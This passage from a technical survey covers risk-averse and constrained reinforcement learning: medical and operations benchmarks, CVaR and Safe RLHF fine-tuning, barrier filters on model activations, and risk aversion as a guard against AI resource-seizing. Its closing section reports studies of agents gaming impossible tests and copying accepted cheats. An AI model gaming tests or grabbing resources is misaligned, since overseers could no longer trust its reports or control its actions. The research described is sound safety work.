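The constrained Markov decision process has also spread through new benchmarks. *MedGym* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) simulates patients with sepsis and acute hypotension, a dangerous fall in blood pressure. In the sepsis version, the agent controls three continuous treatment settings and observes six physiological variables. Its reward depends on an organ failure score, with a penalty for using vasopressors. Blood lactate is a separate measure of safety.

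The simulators work in continuous time. A neural network, trained to satisfy a simplified set of physiological equations, predicts the patient's state after any interval, so the agent can choose both a treatment and how long to continue it. This addresses the problem Frost and colleagues found with fixed time steps. Researchers can also check safety between measurements, which matters because a patient whose lactate is acceptable at 8 a.m. and at noon may have had a dangerous peak at 10 a.m.

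Wang and colleagues test standard constrained algorithms alongside ordinary ones, and compare policies trained for a whole population, a group of similar patients or one individual. They find that treatment timing and the degree of personalisation both affect the results. They test the population and group policies on simulated patients that were not used in training, which is a useful check on generalisation. But the training and test patients come from the same procedure, so an error in the physiological equations would affect both.

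Lactate is also less suitable as a cost than distance to a wall. A robot can start each trip in a safe state, but a patient may arrive with lactate already above the limit. Every policy will then violate the constraint for some time, and a policy that treats sicker patients will appear less safe. To measure harm caused by the policy, researchers would have to compare each patient's lactate with the level that the best available treatment could have achieved.

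The simulator's random variation also causes a problem for studying tail risk. Wang and colleagues add normally distributed noise to each variable independently, with a variance that grows with the time interval, so extreme shocks are very rare and the random shocks to blood pressure and lactate are unrelated. In a real patient, a sudden bleed can affect both at once. A method that controls CVaR in the simulator could still handle such an event badly.

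SafeOR-Gym, a 2025 benchmark, applies the constrained formulation to operations research problems such as scheduling and inventory management. Mathematical optimisation is a strong baseline in this field, because operations researchers already use it to solve many such problems and often know the constraints exactly. In CRAX, another benchmark for constrained learning, none of seven methods performed best on every task. This result suggests that winning on simulated robots is not a good reason to choose a safe-learning algorithm for a hospital or a warehouse.

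### What a change of simulator leaves untested

Most of these studies change the simulator but keep the same mathematical problem: the agent observes a state, chooses an action and receives a numerical reward, whether the state describes a portfolio or a patient. This tests whether an algorithm can handle different dynamics and reward scales. The simulators mostly omit the assumptions that distinguish finance, medicine and control engineering, so success in them is weak evidence about whether a method can work without those assumptions.

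The static risk measure could succeed on all of Moghimi and Ku's tasks and still fail on a trade large enough to move the price, a confounded hospital record or a robot on ice. In both financial tasks, the agent's trades never move the price. The HIV log came from another learning agent, not from doctors, so no unrecorded bedside observations influenced the treatment. In the locomotion tasks, the physics is deterministic and the randomness comes from the starting position and the added penalties, so the agent never meets an unexpected gust or a slippery floor.

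Small changes to the same simulators would make the tests more informative. Researchers could let large trades move the price, hide one of the HIV patient's measurements from the learner but not from the agent that produced the log, or reduce friction in the robot tasks after training. If the risk-averse policy kept its advantage over both the ordinary algorithm and a native baseline, that would be much stronger evidence of transfer than a result on another similar task. If it lost its advantage under only one of these changes, researchers would know which assumption the method had depended on.

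## Risk methods in language-model training

The designer of a simulated robot or market can write the reward as a formula, such as the robot's speed or the profit per trade. Nobody has a formula for a good answer, so developers of language models train a second model to score answers by predicting which ones people prefer. Risk methods then use these scores, which contain errors.

### A response as an episode

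A language model writes one token at a time, and a token is a word or part of a word. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and an episode is one complete response. The reward normally comes at the end. To obtain it, people compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and developers fit a reward model R so that

P(people prefer y to y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(y′) − R(y))).

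A lead of 2 points thus means an 88% chance of being preferred. The developers then train the language model to maximize its score minus a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Some methods also use a cost, which is a separate score for how harmful the response is.

Language-model training avoids some of the difficulties described earlier. Adding a given token to a text always produces the same result, so the dynamics are known exactly. The state also contains the whole response so far, so an agent that minimises static risk needs no extra memory of past rewards. Most of the uncertainty is in the score. The dynamics become uncertain when a language model runs commands on a computer or talks to a person, because the next state then depends on something outside the model.

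### Training on the worst responses

*Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) applied CVaR, the average over the worst share α of outcomes, to this procedure. In each round, the model responded to a batch of prompts. The algorithm learned from all the responses at first, then gradually dropped those with the highest returns until it used only the worst share α. Greenberg and colleagues had proposed this gradual reduction as a remedy for blindness to success. The algorithm applied the ordinary RLHF update to the responses it kept, without giving the worst ones extra weight.

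The model had to continue a film review in a positive tone, or a possibly toxic text without toxicity. The table gives average scores (higher is better) on the most negative or toxic prompts. Sentiment and toxicity scores use different scales.

| Task | Language model | Ordinary RLHF | Risk-averse RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | GPT-2 | −1.16 | −0.44 |
| Toxic comments (Jigsaw) | GPT-2 | 1.69 | 2.06 |
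| RealToxicityPrompts | GPT-2 | 2.56 | 2.83 |
| Film reviews | GPT-J | −1.51 | −1.11 |

The GPT-2 model used here has 117 million parameters and GPT-J has six billion, so both are small by current standards. The GPT-2 figures are averages over three training runs. The GPT-J result comes from a single run that covered only 70% of the training data.

The risk-averse models handled difficult prompts better on average, but the table does not show whether their worst responses improved. The risk-averse GPT-2 also had a better average across all prompts. Ordinary RLHF is designed to maximise that average and should be hard to beat on it, so probably either the ordinary model had not finished learning or the risk-averse model had moved further from its starting point. There is some evidence that the risk-averse model had moved further, since its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts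 normal text, was 47.4 compared with 44.3.

### A model with an adjustable α

Training a separate model for every α takes a lot of compute. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a single model that receives α as an input. During training, they vary α at random and maximise CVaR using the earlier formula with a target b. A second network predicts b for each prompt and α. Training raises b when the share of responses that fall below it is less than α and lowers b when the share is greater, so the algorithm doesn't have to sort responses and discard most of them.

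The main version adds five sets of parameters to the network's attention layers, making the model about 1% larger, and mixes them according to α. Writing α into the prompt instead gave weaker control. Liu and colleagues trained the main version at α = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, then tested it at values in between. The next table shows CVaR for Pythia-70M, a model with 70 million parameters, on a task about harmful requests. The score is the negative of a learned harm cost, so higher is better.

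| Model | α = 0.2 | α = 0.4 | α = 0.6 | α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, with α in the prompt | 0.98 | 1.17 | 1.46 | 1.63 |
| Trained only at α = 0.9 | 5.57 | 6.62 | 7.55 | 8.74 |
| Trained only at α = 0.1 | 8.48 | 8.68 | 9.06 | 9.14 |
| Adjustable | 8.54 | 8.71 | 9.08 | 9.19 |
| Trained separately for each α | 8.58 | 8.73 | 9.10 | 9.21 |

The adjustable model and the model trained only at α = 0.1 both almost match the separately trained ones, and the differences are well within the variation between runs, which is about 0.2. On this task a developer could train once with a small α and keep it fixed. An adjustable α is useful only if caution has a drawback, such as making responses less helpful, and a harm score does not measure helpfulness. On film reviews, the adjustable model scored higher at α = 0.8 (0.90, against 0.79 for the model trained at α = 0.1), but the runs varied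 by 0.2 or more.

The two papers also define the tail differently. Chaudhary and colleagues take the worst responses from a batch of many prompts, while Liu and colleagues take the worst responses to each prompt and average the results. Suppose 90% of prompts always lead to a cost of 0 and 10% always lead to a cost of 10. At α = 0.1, the CVaR of the whole batch is 10. The average CVaR per prompt is 1, the same as the mean, so the second definition gives no extra weight to dangerous prompts. It instead protects each user against an unlucky response.

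### A separate budget for harm

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Safe RLHF*, used the constrained Markov decision process. Their annotators ranked responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and labelled each one as safe or unsafe using 14 categories of harm. For a question about how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer would rank higher for helpfulness, and a refusal would rank higher for harmlessness. The researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings, and a cost model on the harmlessness rankings and safety labels. The cost is positive for unsafe responses and negative for safe ones.

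Dai and colleagues wanted the cost of every possible response to be at most zero. They considered this too hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning and settled for an average:

maximise E[R], subject to E[C] ≤ −d,

where a larger d makes the limit stricter. An adaptive penalty enforces it. After three rounds of training, human evaluators found that Alpaca-7B, the model they started with, had become both more helpful and less harmful.

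A limit on the average cost gives weak protection against large costs when costs cannot fall below zero. Negative costs remove that protection, because very safe answers to some users can offset dangerous answers to others. If 90% of responses have a cost of −5 and the other 10% have a cost of 20, the average is −2.5, so the model meets a limit of zero even though one response in ten is harmful. Chaudhary and colleagues raise the same objection. Counting every safe response as zero would prevent the offsetting.

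Most successors still constrain average cost but change how they enforce the constraint. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty. *Safe RLHF-V* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extends the original approach to multimodal models. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) applies the trade-off between reward and cost during text generation, without changing the language model. HC-RLHF (2025) adds a high-confidence guarantee based on the Seldonian algorithms of Thomas and colleagues.

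Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, constrain the whole distribution of costs. They compare the new model with the starting model percentile by percentile. If Q(q) is the cost at percentile q and w(q) its weight, the constraint is

∫ w(q) max(0, Q_start(q) − Q_new(q)) dq ≥ κ.

Putting all the weight on the worst outcomes gives a version based on CVaR. The formula counts improvements but does not subtract deteriorations. With equal weights and κ = 10, a new model satisfies the constraint if its cost is 20 lower in 90% of percentiles and 50 higher in the worst tenth, because the weighted improvements add up to 18. Chittepu and colleagues' proof that the chosen risk measure improves by at least κ applies only when no weighted percentile gets worse. They expect training to come close to meeting this condition, but the constraint does not require it.

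### Filters on text and commands

A control barrier filter needs a measured state and a definition of failure. When a language model directs a robot, the filter can use the same state measurements and definition of failure as it would with any other policy. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey, describes filters that adjust a language model's commands before they reach the machine. The safety guarantee still depends on the physical model and the sensors.

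Text has no position or speed, so *BarrierSteer* (2026) instead uses the network's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it generates text. The activations change with each token, forming a path that a learned barrier steers away from unsafe regions. Developers can read activations exactly, whereas a robot's camera image may be late or blurred. The method's weak point is its definition of failure, because that definition has to be learned from examples.

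*Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) treats the boundary of a toxicity classifier as the edge of the safe set. Ordinary barrier filters allow text to come arbitrarily close to this edge, so Singh and colleagues add a margin to absorb modelling errors and disturbances. They prove that text generation that starts outside the margin never enters it, provided the filter can move the activations in the required directions. So far they have simulated this on a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models.

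The proof applies only to the classifier's output. If the classifier does not recognise an insult in new slang, toxic text may still lie far from the boundary, and a wider margin won't help. For an agent that runs commands, developers can write down part of the failure set. For example, a filter can block every command that deletes files outside one folder, but nobody can write an equally precise rule against misleading emails.

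### Risk aversion from small stakes to large ones

Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill have proposed making AI systems themselves risk-averse about money, computing power and other resources they could gain. A system with bad goals might then prefer a modest, reliable payment for cooperating to a small chance of seizing far more. Developers can only afford to train on small gambles, so the plan depends on whether this risk aversion carries over to enormous ones.

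Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, tested this on Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion parameters. They trained it on gambles with prizes of up to $100. Their target was the utility function

u(x) = −exp(−βx), with β = 0.01 per dollar,

which amounts to entropic risk applied to the agent's own gains. An agent with this utility values a coin flip for $100 at about $38. It therefore takes a certain $40 over the coin flip, but it also takes a 75% chance of $600 over a certain $5.

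Before training, the model chose the safe "cooperate" option in 2% of situations with astronomically high stakes. Training on worked examples raised this to about 70%, and training on pairs of better and worse answers raised it to 52%. Adjusting the model's activations instead raised it to 39%. The effect extended at least partly across 98 orders of magnitude and appeared in four other models. Zhang and colleagues do not consider this reliable enough for a failsafe. If the choices were independent, a model that cooperates 70% of the time would have only a 3% chance of cooperating ten times in a row.

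In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) used newer models with 9 to 31 billion parameters. They wrote descriptions of a risk-averse character, gave them to a copy of each model, and trained the original to respond like the copy without being given the descriptions. They trained the models on open-ended situations but tested them on choices among gambles with stated probabilities.

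When Dhoot and colleagues changed the test's format, for example by hiding the choice inside a longer task, the best character-trained Qwen models made the intended choice in 90% and 95% of cases, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained directly on the menus. Part of that gap may be due to chance, since the researchers picked the best of twelve descriptions. On the two Gemma models, training on the menus worked as well as character training or better, and the larger character-trained model rejected every favourable gamble in a test for excessive caution. All four models also developed an unintended stronger preference for immediate rewards.

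These choices involve imaginary money. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) attached consequences to bets, such as a loss of computing hardware, and found that Anthropic's Opus 5 and Moonshot's Kimi became more cautious when they chose on behalf of an AI system. The paper does not establish whether the models treated the stakes as real. Even a perfect result would cover only one kind of danger, because a system that is cautious with its own resources can still harm people when doing so puts few of those resources at risk.

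### Errors in the tail of a learned score

Tail-risk training relies on the worst scores belonging to the worst outcomes. Suppose 1% of a model's responses are harmful, and the cost model flags 95% of these but also 2% of the harmless ones. Two thirds of the flagged responses are then false alarms. If training reduces real harm to 0.1% and the error rates stay the same, false alarms make up 95% of the flagged responses. As harm falls, more of the remaining training therefore goes into avoiding harmless responses. The harmful responses that the cost model misses never enter the tail of high-cost responses, so training does not discourage them.

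Chittepu and colleagues' results are consistent with this concern. The cost model used in training classified 97% of responses from their CVaR version as safe, against 93% for Safe RLHF and 55% for the starting model. They then used a different language model, GPT-4o-mini, to compare responses to adversarial prompts from another benchmark. Against Safe RLHF, the CVaR version won 29% of comparisons, lost 25% and tied the rest, and these rates varied by about seven points between runs. Another version, whose weights rise exponentially towards the tail, did better, with 28% wins and 20% losses. Because the two evaluations also used different prompts, cost-model errors are only one possible reason for the narrow lead over Safe RLHF in the second.

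Large gains are more credible than differences of a few points between two trained models, especially when the judge is another language model. The gain was large in Liu and colleagues' test of harmful requests, where a separate judge model almost never chose the untrained model with α in its prompt over the adjustable one. Liu and colleagues suggest asking people to score several responses to each prompt and averaging the worst scores. This would test the tail directly, though detecting rare harms would require a great many responses.

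### Agents that copy one another

Estimates of how often a group of agents will fail usually treat the agents as independent, as clinical trials do with patients. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested what happens when agents can see one another's work. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents, most of them running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent received a programming problem with a test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade cheating and told agents to report any task they could not complete.

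| Situation | Share of agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| In a team, with only honest work visible | 4% |
| In a team, with an accepted cheat visible | 94% |
| After an AI reviewer had judged a visible cheat | 34% |
| In a network, with no cheating neighbour | 2% |
| In a network, with a cheating neighbour | 44% |

The contrast between 4% and 94% probably overstates the effect of seeing a cheat, because those teammates were working on the same problems, and some problems may have been easier to cheat on. In a more controlled experiment, Vaid planted the cheats and varied only their number. With no planted cheats, 44% of agents cheated, apparently because the instructions mentioned that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. A single accepted cheat raised this to 96%.

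These rates show that assuming independence can greatly underestimate how often a whole team cheats. If four agents each cheat with a probability of 44%, independently of one another, all four will do so about 4% of the time. But there is a 90% chance that at least one cheats. If the others see this cheat accepted and each follows with a probability of 96%, the whole team cheats about 80% of the time. Tests of single agents would miss this, so developers need to test whole teams and count each team as one observation.

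The AI reviewer ran the same model as the workers but rarely shared their failures, approving only one of 172 cheats. However, the rejected code stayed visible, and a third of the agents who saw it cheated anyway. Behavior also differed between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 runs where it could see an accepted cheat. By the rule of three, its cheating rate in that situation is probably below 4%, or somewhat higher if repeated runs on the same problem are not independent.

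In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread from one planted cheater to 30% of agents after three rounds. This happened on only one of the two problems Vaid used. None of the 3,055 agents given the other problem cheated. All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, so it is unclear how far the result extends to other kinds of task.

Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating in the networks from 30% to 12%. In teams, 20% of agents cheated after a warning if nobody had yet accepted the cheat, compared with 82% if the system had already accepted it. Vaid therefore recommends circulating warnings before code is accepted, and accepting it only after it passes hidden tests.

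Restarting agents may also help. On a new problem in the same conversation, 70% of agents cheated if they had seen a cheat accepted, compared with 32% if they had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, it cheated 39% of the time if the first agent had seen a cheat accepted and 32% if it had not. A developer who finds a cheat could therefore pause the team, remove the code from the shared record and continue with new agents, much as an exchange halts trading. Vaid has not tested whether removing the code stops the cheat from spreading.
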